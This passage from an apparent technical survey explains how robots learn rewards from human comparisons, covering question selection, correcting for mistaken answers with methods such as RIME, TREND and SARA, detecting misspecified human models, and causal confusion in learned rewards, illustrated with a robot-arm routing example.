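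An answer is more useful when more deliveries remain. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that plans its requests across a whole sequence of tasks. For each task, the robot can act alone, ask to be taught a skill, ask how the person wants the task done, or ask the person to do it. It asks about a preference only if the expected benefit over the remaining tasks outweighs the burden of asking.

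The researchers tested the planner on a real conveyor, where an arm had to sort 20 objects using the person's preferred grasps and bins. Over four runs, it asked about preferences an average of 1.5 times, compared with 14 for a method that asked whenever it was unsure. Its total cost was 870, compared with 1,075, in units the researchers had chosen. But it also left more objects for the person to handle, 12.25 compared with 9.75, so it avoided some questions by giving the person more work. A trained model provided the demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how burdened a real worker would feel. The planner also needs to know the upcoming tasks in advance and assumes that preferences don't change.

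### Finding better questions

A robot can't choose a good pair if its list of candidates doesn't contain one. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates candidates by drawing several sets of weights from the robot's current belief and planning the best trajectory for each. For the arm, this would produce A and B, the favourite routes of the two kinds of worker. *CRED* also generates new scenes, for example by moving objects around a table, in case the current layout doesn't reveal an important difference. In experiments, it learned more accurate rewards than earlier methods and received higher user ratings. At a workbench, the worker would have to judge these scenes in simulation, because rearranging the bench for every question would be impractical.

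*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the person's demonstrations to decide what to ask about. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, discards its estimates for those they taught poorly, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about them. The robot also tells the person which of these features to watch.

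In a study with 12 people and a simulated arm carrying coffee, both changes improved the learned reward after ten questions. The explanations also made the questions easier and reduced workload, but people did not significantly prefer having them. The researchers told the program which feature was poorly taught, but a real robot would have to work that out.

Directing attention to one feature can also hide the trade-off the robot needs to learn. If workers judge A and B on clearance alone, both kinds will usually choose B, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.77, so the answer gives the robot only 0.03 bits of information on average about which kind it is working with. In the paper's simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of these explanations likewise peaked early and then declined.

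Better features can also reduce the number of questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) recorded 25 people browsing sounds, videos and head movements for a small robot. They trained a network to place the behaviours each person opened close together, and away from those the person ignored. With 42 new people, the resulting features required fewer interactions than features learned without human input.

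### Showing people that the robot is improving

A robot that chooses questions by information gain keeps showing people options it can't easily rank, even after it has learned a lot. These options are often mediocre, and people notice. For example, an arm that is 95% sure the worker is careful would still show them route A in its next question, and the worker might reasonably conclude that it had ignored their earlier answers.

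*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CMA-ES-IG. It builds on CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that samples some behaviours, asks the person to rank them, and moves its next samples towards the ones they liked. The behaviours improve, but they can look too similar to rank. CMA-ES-IG therefore draws a larger sample, groups similar behaviours, and shows the person the behaviour at the centre of each group. "IG" stands for information gain, but the method doesn't calculate it and relies instead on the options being clearly different.

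Fourteen people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and taught a small robot to make gestures. They used three methods and ranked three behaviours at a time. The first two ratings below run from 0 to 8. The third runs from 0 (last place) to 2 (first place).

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt | Easy to use | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
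| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People significantly preferred CMA-ES-IG to both alternatives, although it was not significantly easier to use than information gain. These ratings don't show that it learned their preferences more accurately. In simulations, information gain was more accurate with four or eight features, while CMA-ES-IG did better with 16 or 32. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG also produced a question in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds. For an arm with two features, information gain is probably the better way to learn the weights, if the worker will tolerate the questions.

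### Choosing the kind of help

A robot sometimes needs more help than a choice between two options. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) describes a robot that decides during a task whether to ask for a choice, a correction or full remote control. It generates 50 possible continuations of its movement and measures how widely they vary. It then estimates how much of this variation each kind of help would remove, penalizing help that takes more effort. If an arm's possible movements fall into two tight groups, a choice between them is enough. If they spread all over the bench, the worker may need to take control.

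Ten people tried REALM on a task in which an arm fitted a part into a holder and then dropped it into a red or blue bin. The arm had no camera, so it needed help finding the part, turning it and choosing the bin. REALM took less time and less input than a robot that handed over full control whenever it was unsure. Seven people preferred REALM, and some of the others liked the simplicity of a single kind of control.

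REALM doesn't learn a reward, so it may ask for the same help again. It also uses effort penalties set by hand and assumes a fixed β and a nearly perfect helper.

### When the assumed noise level is wrong

A question that is most informative under an assumed noise level can mislead the robot if that level is wrong. Suppose the arm assumes β = 10 when the worker's true β is 2. It then expects 0.93 bits from asking about A and B, nearly enough to determine whether the worker is careful or hurried. But a careful worker will answer "A" by mistake about one time in five. The arm would then be 99.9% sure, wrongly, that the worker was hurried, and it would stop asking if it required an expected gain of more than 0.05 bits per question.

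Assuming too low a β makes the robot more cautious about each answer, but it also makes the robot underestimate how much it would learn from a question. At β = 1, the arm would expect to gain 0.052 bits from the first question and at most 0.049 from the next. It would stop after one answer, at most 64% sure which kind of worker it has. An engineer who lowers β for safety therefore also needs to reconsider how many bits a question must be expected to provide before the robot asks it.

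The noise level also affects which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they were unreliable. This held even when people were equally reliable at both. An unreliable demonstrator can produce any of many uninformative trajectories, which a comparison can leave out.

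The same paper estimates β by asking people to give feedback as if they had a known reward. Seven people did this in a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. A robot that used the estimates to choose between demonstrations and comparisons learned significantly better than one that assumed β = 1. A worker at the bench could similarly answer a few practice questions as if only clearance mattered, but they might answer more carefully than they would during a busy shift.

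## Fitting a reward to answers that contain mistakes

The arm in the running example has only two weights to learn. Many robots instead learn a reward network, which is a neural network that scores each step of a movement directly from measurements such as joint angles and positions. Such a network can make up for features missing from the list, but its thousands of adjustable parameters also let it learn people's mistakes.

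### How one wrong answer changes the reward

For each question, the robot stores the person's answer, or label, along with the two short clips they compared. The network's scores, added up over a clip, give the clip's reward, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the two rewards into a probability for the answer. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss called cross-entropy, averaged over all the stored answers:

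loss = −ln P(the answer the person gave)

Suppose the network already gives "B" a probability of 0.80 against "A". A correct "B" then has a loss of 0.22, and a mistaken "A" has a loss of 1.61. Each answer pushes the gap between the two rewards in its own direction, in proportion to the probability of the opposite answer, so the mistake pushes four times as hard as a correct answer. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, point out that this imbalance grows without limit as the gap widens. When "B" has a predicted probability of 0.99, one mistaken "A" cancels the push of 99 correct answers.

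This does little harm when the answers concern the same pair, or when the reward has only a few weights. If people pick B four times in five, the pushes from the two answers balance when the predicted probability of B is 0.80. But a network's training data rarely include the same pair twice. The network can usually fit a wrong answer by raising the reward for an incidental detail that distinguishes the mislabelled pair, such as an odd elbow angle. This lowers the average loss, but the policy then earns reward for bending the elbow oddly.

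### Five scripted teachers

To study mistakes, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and with real people they usually don't. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced scripted teachers, programs that answer comparisons using a known reward but make specific kinds of mistakes.

| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities | β = 1 |
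| Myopic | Picks the higher reward, but counts each step less than the one after it | Factor of 0.9 per step |
| Mistaken | Picks the higher reward, then sometimes reverses the answer | 10% of answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips score below a threshold | Threshold varies by task |
| Equal | Answers "about equal" if the rewards are close | Threshold varies by task |

The myopic teacher would guide the arm poorly because it gives less weight to earlier steps. If route A passes close to the worker's hands 20 steps before the hand-over, that near miss counts for only 0.9^20, or 12%, of what it would count at the end.

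Lee and colleagues tried each teacher on two simulated walking tasks and two simulated arm tasks. One of the algorithms they trained, PEBBLE, first explores without feedback, then alternates between asking questions and practising. PEBBLE did fairly well with the skipping and equal teachers, and on a four-legged robot these teachers were more useful than one that always picked the better clip. It often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers.

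The stochastic teacher errs mostly when two clips are nearly equal, while the mistaken teacher errs just as often when one clip is obviously better. Real people may not behave like either teacher. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that, on easy tasks, some algorithms did better with scripted teachers than with people, and warns that tests with scripted teachers can mislead.

### What random mistakes cost

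The mistaken teacher is the easiest to analyse. If it reverses each answer with probability e, the flip rate, the Bradley–Terry probability P becomes

P with flips = (1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P)

Subtracting one half from each side gives

P with flips − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (P − ½)

Flipping answers at a rate e therefore multiplies the distance between each answer's probability and 50% by 1 − 2e. At a flip rate of 10%, 80% of that distance remains, and at 50% none does. Averaging more answers can make up for a partial loss, but the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so the robot needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers as it would without flips.

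| Flip rate | Careful worker picks B over A | Information from the question (bits) | Answers needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.186 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.116 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.064 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.028 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.007 | 25 times |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound of the same form for language models trained on comparisons. The method's error is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) times the square root of d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of answers. In the arm example, the information column falls at almost the rate the formula predicts, although an upper bound doesn't have to describe a typical case.

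An ordinary fit would still be biased even with unlimited answers. *ROPO* (2024), which also concerns language models, proves that flips pull the fitted probability towards one half in exactly the way shown above. As long as e is below one half, the arm would still rank A and B correctly, but it would underestimate the gap in reward between them. With 10% flips, even the most obvious question gets the right answer only 90% of the time, so at β = 2 the fitted rewards of two routes can differ by at most 1.1. A true gap of 0.7 would be fitted as 0.53, and a true gap of 2.0 as 1.02. Something nearly three times as bad as a slow delivery, such as a near collision, would therefore seem only about twice as bad.

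### Changing the loss

The simplest remedy is to fit the reward using the probability with flips, which for the arm means putting it into Bayes' rule. With e = 0.1, a single "B" raises the probability that the worker is careful to 0.68 instead of 0.72. The flip rate also limits the effect of setting β too high. If β is wrongly set to 10, a 10% flip rate limits the probability after one "B" to 0.89 instead of 0.98.

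Label smoothing looks similar but has a different effect. It treats every "B" as 90% "B" and 10% "A", which keeps the network from becoming too confident. But flips already move the answer probabilities towards one half, and smoothing moves them further. If a careful worker would answer "B" with probability 0.80, flips reduce that to 0.74 and smoothing reduces it to 0.69. Lee and colleagues found that smoothing did not help.

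Chowdhury and colleagues propose a loss that removes the bias instead:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the given answer − e × loss for the opposite answer] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.1 and a predicted probability of 0.80 for B, the corrected loss is 0.05 for an answer of "B" and 1.78 for an answer of "A". If the worker prefers B and one answer in ten is flipped, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, the same as the uncorrected loss for a correct answer.

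The correction works only on average, so the robot still needs the extra answers. The correction also requires the value of e, which Chowdhury and colleagues choose by cross-validation, trying several values on answers held back from training. As the network becomes more confident of an answer, the loss for the opposite answer grows without limit, so a flexible network can keep lowering the corrected loss indefinitely by memorising the training answers.

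A single flip rate also assumes that every question is equally likely to be answered wrongly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each pair, again for language models. A pair with a rate of 0.5 then has no influence on training, and for a pair with a higher rate, the loss favours the opposite of the recorded answer.

### Filtering out suspicious answers

Networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, used this to look for wrong answers during training, on the assumption that an answer the network still finds improbable is probably a mistake. RIME became the method that later work on noisy answers compares itself with. At each update of the reward network it does three things:

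1. **Work out how improbable a wrong answer should look.** If every correct answer has a loss of at most 0.22, the network gives each of them a probability of at least 0.80. A wrong answer then has a probability of at most 0.20, and a loss of at least 1.61. RIME calculates this limit from the highest loss among the answers it kept last time.
2. **Add a margin.** The robot's movements change as it learns, so a correct answer about an unfamiliar movement can have a high loss too. RIME adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, starting at 3 and falling to 1. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the threshold would fall from 3.11 to 2.11. RIME would at first set aside only answers with a predicted probability below 4%, and later those below 12%.
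3. **Reverse the most extreme answers.** If the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning that the network gave the answer less than one chance in a thousand, RIME flips the label and trains on the result. It leaves out the answers between the two thresholds.

A reward network with random initial parameters provides no basis for judging people's answers, and early misjudgements build on each other. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a warm start to RIME. Before anyone answers a question, PEBBLE explores using a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward network to predict this exploration reward, then carries the network, the policy and the policy's value estimates into the next phase. The warm start adds no information about what people want, but it prevents the drop in performance that usually follows when a new reward replaces the exploration reward.

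Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE and several modified versions of it, using a teacher that mistakenly reversed 30% of its answers. Walker and Quadruped are simulated walking robots, scored by the total true reward they collect. Button Press and Hammer are tasks for a simulated arm.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
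| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE with mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| PEBBLE with truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Mean absolute error and truncated cross-entropy are robust losses, which limit how much any one answer can add to the total loss. They helped, and label smoothing again didn't. The much simpler method of dropping the answers with the highest losses nearly matched RIME on Quadruped and Button Press, but it had the advantage of a drop limit equal to the true error rate, 30%. On Walker, RIME needed both of its parts. The warm start alone reached 483 and the two thresholds alone reached 457.

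These results took many answers, and a worker is unlikely to answer even 500 questions about a robot arm. RIME reached 80% on Button Press with 20,000 comparisons but only 39% with 10,000. On Walker, halving the answers from 1,000 to 500 cut the score from 741 to 493.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a test with five students who had no background in robotics. The students gave 100 answers while a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row, and did far better than PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random errors, the 100 answers would have been about as informative as four correct ones, which seems too few to teach a backflip. More likely, many of the students' "errors" concerned clips that were about equally bad, or reflected a different idea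 of a good backflip from the experts'.

A single network can also reinforce its own errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three networks at once. Each picks the 60% of answers with the lowest loss, and the next network trains on them. With 40% of labels wrong on the Hammer task, this raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. By the flip formula, 1,000 answers with 40% errors are worth 40 correct ones, while 600 answers with 20% errors are worth 216. The real gain must be smaller, because the networks tend to select answers that agree with what they have already learned.

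On Button Press, again with 40% of the answers wrong, PEBBLE failed completely, while the three networks succeeded about 40% of the time. Adding a single expert demonstration raised their success rate to about 90%. Huang and colleagues found that the share of answers to keep should roughly match the share that are correct, so TREND also needs an estimate of the error rate.

### Where the mistakes fall

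RIME and TREND were both developed using tests that flipped answers at random. Li and colleagues tested RIME against mistakes that depend on what the clips contain. In one version, the teacher errs more often when the two clips have more similar raw measurements. In another, it errs when one clip involves much larger joint torques, since jerky movement is hard to judge. A third reverses the answers for which the reward network predicts the smallest difference between clips, and hybrids combine this with one of the first two. The table gives RIME's average score over five runs with 30% of answers wrong.

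| Which answers are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with different torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Clips the network can't separate | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips the network can't separate | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Different torques, and the network can't separate them | 338 | 403 | 130 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, every kind of patterned mistake did more damage than random flips, but on Walker most did less. Scores also varied a lot between runs, by more than 200 points in the worst case. Li and colleagues measured a score of 363 for random flips on Walker, about half the 741 that Cheng and colleagues reported at the same error rate, so some of RIME's original advantage may depend on details of the set-up.

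Li and colleagues then compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that do nothing about wrong answers. Across all kinds and rates of patterned mistakes, RIME came first in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. With four methods, chance alone would put it first 25% of the time, so its filter seems to have hurt on HalfCheetah and helped modestly on the other two. SURF did worst overall. It uses its own reward network to label extra pairs, which probably multiplies the teacher's mistakes.

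Their most striking result came from CartPole, a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The teacher, a small model that takes images and text as input, got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, yet training still succeeded, with a score of −201. When answers were flipped at random at the same rate, the score was −2,237. By the formula above, random flips at that rate would require about 140 times as many answers.

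The model's mistakes were mostly about pairs of nearly identical images, and such mistakes can have little effect on a reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an answer changes each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature between the two options. Suppose a careful worker wrongly prefers A to B. Their clearances differ by 0.6, so the mistake changes the clearance weight a lot. If the worker instead misjudges B against a near-copy whose clearance is lower by 0.01, the change is about 95 times smaller. If the arm later chooses the near-copy, the result will be almost as good.

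In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) proves a more general version for a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. Random flips shrink the average update by a factor of 1 − 2e, even for the clearest comparisons. If mistakes become rarer as the gap between two options grows, the clear comparisons keep almost their full weight and the update still favours better outcomes. In Yu's experiments with 25% of answers wrong, random flips made the method collapse, while mistakes between nearly equal options barely affected it. A habit of picking whichever option comes first also did little damage. At the bench, the robot can guard against this habit by showing the two routes in random order.

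Li and colleagues' results for clips the network can't separate seem to contradict this, but Yu's proof requires the chance of a mistake to stay below one half. Li and colleagues' teacher reversed every answer below its threshold, so it was always wrong on those questions. The predicted difference can also be small when the real one is large. Early in training, for example, the arm's network may give A and B almost the same reward even though the worker cares a lot about which one the arm takes.

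Mistakes on near ties can also hurt training when nearly every question is one. Yu trained a simulated lander with a language model as the judge. It landed far less often than one trained on perfect answers, because early attempts were almost all crashes and the judge could hardly tell them apart. *SPEAR* (2026) addresses this by predicting which pairs a vision-language teacher can tell apart and asking about those.

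A larger model from the same family was an exception to the CartPole result. It was wrong only 7% of the time, yet its answers led to a score of −158, compared with −22 for random flips at the same rate. This was a single run, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the same explanation, since a few mistakes in a place that matters can do more harm than many scattered ones.

### Learning from the whole set of preferred movements

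SARA, Rajaram and colleagues' method, puts every clip that won a comparison in one set and every clip that lost in another, instead of fitting pairs. One network summarises each clip, and a second summarises random halves of each set. Training makes the summaries of the two winning halves more alike, and less like those of the losing halves. The reward for a new movement is its similarity to the summary of all the winners. A bad clip that won by mistake has little in common with the other winners, so it changes the summary only slightly.

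Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on recorded data from simulated walking robots and a simulated kitchen, with 100 to 500 labelled pairs per dataset, and reversed up to 40% of the labels. On one dataset for a hopping robot, SARA scored 85 with no added errors, 83 with 20% of labels reversed, and 66 with 40%. The Preference Transformer, which fits pairs in the usual way, scored 74, 50 and 59 at the same error rates. Its higher score at 40% than at 20% suggests that some of the differences between methods are due to chance.

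SARA beat the Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 combinations of task and error rate, and scored 5.5 points higher on average across all 24. It beat a version that drops the highest losses in 18 combinations, and scored 4.9 points higher on average. Both differences were statistically significant, although the test treated the 24 results as independent when they came from only six datasets. On a second hopper dataset with no added errors, however, SARA scored 80 and another method scored 108.

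For the arm, SARA would lose useful information about how a worker ranks the routes. If the worker prefers B to M and M to A, M goes into both sets, which only roughly preserves the order of the three. Splitting the pairs also removes their context. The preferred route over a crowded bench might pass closer to the worker than the rejected route over an empty one, so a robot that pooled the two could learn that clearance doesn't matter.

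### Starting from a reasonable guess

A robot can also learn a reward while relying less on people's answers. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prior reward and uses comparisons only to learn a correction to it. The prior can be an engineer's rough guess, a reward written by a language model, or one inferred from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

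| Prior reward on Button Press | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Engineer's guess | 99% | 46% |
| Written by a language model | 91% | 49% |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

The engineer guessed only that the gripper should get close to the object and the object close to its goal. That guess was enough to make wrong answers almost harmless when they were one in ten, but not when they were one in seven.

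Five volunteers also gave 400 answers about opening a window, and the robot learned faster with a prior than PEBBLE did without one. But the screen showed each clip's true reward as a hint, so the volunteers probably made fewer mistakes than they would have without it. Cao and colleagues' policies also worked on a real Franka arm, but those policies had learned from correct, computer-generated answers.

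### Mistakes in demonstrations

Mistakes in demonstrations often go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random flips eventually do. If the careful worker who found the wide swing awkward demonstrates route M ten times, the probability of "careful" falls from 0.5 to 0.24. Ten comparisons with a 10% flip rate, of which seven favour B, would instead raise it to 0.93. The filters above wouldn't help with the demonstrations, because they detect answers that disagree with the rest and these agree with each other.

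A good demonstration, however, can make up for many bad answers, as TREND's jump from 40% to 90% shows. Yet demonstrations were the weakest prior for Cao and colleagues, probably because the two methods use them differently. TREND copies the demonstrated actions directly, which gets the robot to the interesting part of the task. Cao and colleagues infer a reward from 50 demonstrations, and that reward is unreliable wherever the demonstrators never went. Neither experiment used clumsy demonstrations.

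### A procedure for the arm

Before choosing a remedy, an engineer can estimate the noise by repeating some questions, far enough apart that the worker won't remember the first answer. If the worker gives the same answer in a fraction a of the repeats, and every answer has the same probability e of being flipped, then (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. The robot therefore needs 1/(2a − 1) times as many answers as it would from someone who makes no mistakes. Lyu and colleagues found 79% agreement with an ordinary display, which implies a flip rate of 12% and 1.7 times as many answers. They found 89% with their improved display, which implies a flip rate of 6% and 1.3 times as many answers, about a quarter fewer than with the ordinary display.

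Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate. If 16 agree, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%, and the multiplier anywhere from 1 to 4. Seeing which questions the worker answers inconsistently is more useful. If nearly all of them are close calls, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this, and filtering is more likely to remove good answers than bad ones. If the worker also contradicts themselves on obvious questions, the robot's model needs a flip rate.

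If the reward has two weights and the worker has given a few dozen answers, putting that flip rate into Bayes' rule is enough. A reward network needs more protection from mistakes, and the simplest first step is to add a rough hand-written prior or one good demonstration. After that, dropping the answers with the highest losses is worth trying before a more elaborate filter such as RIME. The engineer should compare either filter with a plain fit, using clear questions that the worker has answered the same way twice, because Li and colleagues' results show that filtering can make the learned reward worse. A filter will also discard the first answers of a worker who has really changed their mind.

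Collecting more answers is the right fix when mistakes are random and fairly rare. If 12 flawless answers would determine the trade-off between time and clearance, a 10% flip rate raises the number needed to about 19, and a 20% rate to about 33. At 30% it takes 75, and improving the video or choosing more distinct routes will probably take less of the worker's time than answering 75 questions.

Extra answers don't help if the worker makes the same mistake every time. Someone who can't see the arm pass behind their shoulder will misjudge that route consistently. Their answers to repeated questions will agree, and each new answer will make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

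## Checking whether the model of the person is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the robot's model of the person and how the person really chooses or what they care about. It can occur, for example, when a worker misjudges a route the same way every time. Unlike random mistakes, this mismatch doesn't average out.

### A feature the robot doesn't measure

Suppose a hurried worker leaves an open laptop on the bench under route A. They don't want parts carried over it, so any route that passes over it loses 1.5 in reward. Route A is now worth 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 to them and route B is still worth 1.6, so at β = 2 they pick B over A with probability 0.90.

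The robot measures only time and clearance, so it can explain a choice of B only by clearance. After nine answers of "B" and one of "A", it assigns a 99.9% probability to the worker being careful. Allowing a continuous range of weights doesn't correct the error. If the weight on time were fixed at its true value of 2, the robot would estimate the weight on clearance at 3.5, when the true value is 1.

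This does little harm while the laptop stays where it is, since route B is almost the best one for this worker. If the worker puts the laptop away, the arm keeps swinging wide for no reason. If they move it under route B, the arm carries every part over the laptop.

### Noticing that nothing fits

The laptop's owner could also guide the arm by hand. Their best route is M, which is faster than B and avoids the laptop, but neither kind of worker in the robot's model would rank M first. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of misfit as a warning that the model may be wrong. In that paper, the robot infers β along with the weights. The inferred β is high if some set of weights explains what the person did; otherwise the behaviour looks random and β is low.

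Suppose the owner guides the arm along M four times, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to β = 0, 2 and 10. Four demonstrations of M have a probability of 0.012 at β = 0, about 0.003 at β = 2 and less than one in a million at β = 10. The probability that β is 0 rises to 78%, while the probability of "careful" falls only from 0.5 to 0.48, so the robot stays with route B. A robot with β fixed at 10 would assign a 99.7% probability to the worker being hurried and would take route A, over the laptop.

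This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

estimated β = k / (2λ × [size of push² − size of smallest push²])

Here k is the number of directions in which a person can push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. With k = 2 and λ = 1, a push of size 3 gives a β of 1.7 if a push of 2.9 would have been enough, but only 0.13 if a push of 1 would have been enough. Someone who shoves the arm sideways off the laptop changes its clearance only a little for the effort, so β is low. The less likely it is that the push concerned a feature the robot knows, the more the robot scales down its usual change to the weights.

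Twelve people tried the method on a real arm carrying a cup. When they corrected something the robot didn't measure, the robot's final behaviour was significantly closer to what they had been asked to teach than it was with a fixed β. The two methods did about equally well when people corrected something the robot did measure. People also noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't feel that the robot understood the task any better. They were right, because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing. The arm would still return to the laptop after every push.

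This check can also miss a problem. Bobu's group asked 12 other people to demonstrate keeping the cup away from their body, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, β was correctly low. From another, some of the demonstrations also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did measure, so it wrongly inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. The comparisons between A and B above would cause the same kind of error, because clearance explains them so well.

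The check can also raise false alarms. When people demonstrated keeping the cup low over the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured dropping it to table height immediately. A single demonstration could therefore leave the robot unsure even though the feature was on its list. A low β means that something is wrong with the model, but the problem could be a missing feature or an inaccurate account of how people choose.

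### Teaching the missing feature

A robot whose model may be missing a feature can ask the person to teach it that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this, called FERL. When β is low, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. In the laptop example, the worker would start with the robot's arm above the laptop and move the arm away until they felt comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

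A neural network learns a score between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace. Every pair of positions on a trace counts as a comparison under the Bradley–Terry model, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. The robot also assumes that all the traces start at about the same score and end at about the same score. The robot then adds the learned score to its list of features and uses it to reinterpret the push that started the process.

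In three tasks with a real arm and an expert teacher, FERL learned more accurate rewards than a neural-network version of IRL that used full demonstrations. Twelve people then taught features in simulation. Their features were much better than untrained ones, and the resulting rewards were still better than those IRL had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. A worker who only feels that a route is "uncomfortable" may not know where to start a trace.

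Adding the feature also doesn't show how much it matters. While the laptop lies under A, a strong preference for clearance and a dislike of the laptop predict the same answers about A and B. To tell these apart, the robot needs to ask about B and M, which both avoid the laptop. A careful worker would pick B 73% of the time, and the hurried owner of the laptop 48%.

### When the reward depends on the wrong feature

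Causal confusion occurs when a robot learns a reward that depends on something that merely accompanies the preferred behaviour. This can happen even if the robot measures everything relevant. A related failure occurs even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always on the right during training, so programs learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

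Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks on about 52,000 error-free comparisons in three simulated robot tasks. The networks had all the information they needed and predicted new comparisons well, but policies trained using these networks often performed very badly.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
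|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training wasn't the cause. In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned that a smaller signed distance was better. This is true until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that the distance becomes negative, so the robot got an even higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

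The test comparisons didn't reveal this because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. A policy trained to maximise the reward can produce movements that nobody has compared. Tien and colleagues also found that noisy answers made the confusion worse.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot, but an engineer has to know which inputs are irrelevant. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) introduces R2N, a method that tries to find them automatically. R2N first deletes random connections from the inputs to the reward network. During training, it repeatedly removes the weakest connections and adds the same number where they would reduce the loss fastest. It does something similar in the networks that control the robot.

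R2N was tested on simulated walking and running robots where meaningless inputs made up 90% of the total, and on a standing humanoid where they made up 70%. Adding R2N to PEBBLE and two other preference-learning methods significantly improved both learning speed and final performance. However, the teacher was a program that made no mistakes, and the extra inputs were pure noise, whereas causal confusion involves features that do predict the answers. In the laptop example, R2N would probably keep a connection to clearance, because clearance reduces the loss.

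### Asking people for their reasons

A worker who says "B, because of the laptop" rules out the clearance explanation immediately. Two papers from 2026 train reward models on people's reasons as well as their preferences.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ReCouPLe. A language model turns the reason given for each preference into a direction in the space the reward network uses to represent movements. The method splits each movement's score into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference. A stricter version also pushes the remainders of the two movements to be equal.

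In one experiment, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The test swapped the colours.

| Training for the picking task | Accuracy after colour swap |
|---|---|
| Picking only, no reasons | 54% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60% |
| Two tasks, predicting reasons as a side task | 62% |
| Two tasks, ReCouPLe | 82% |

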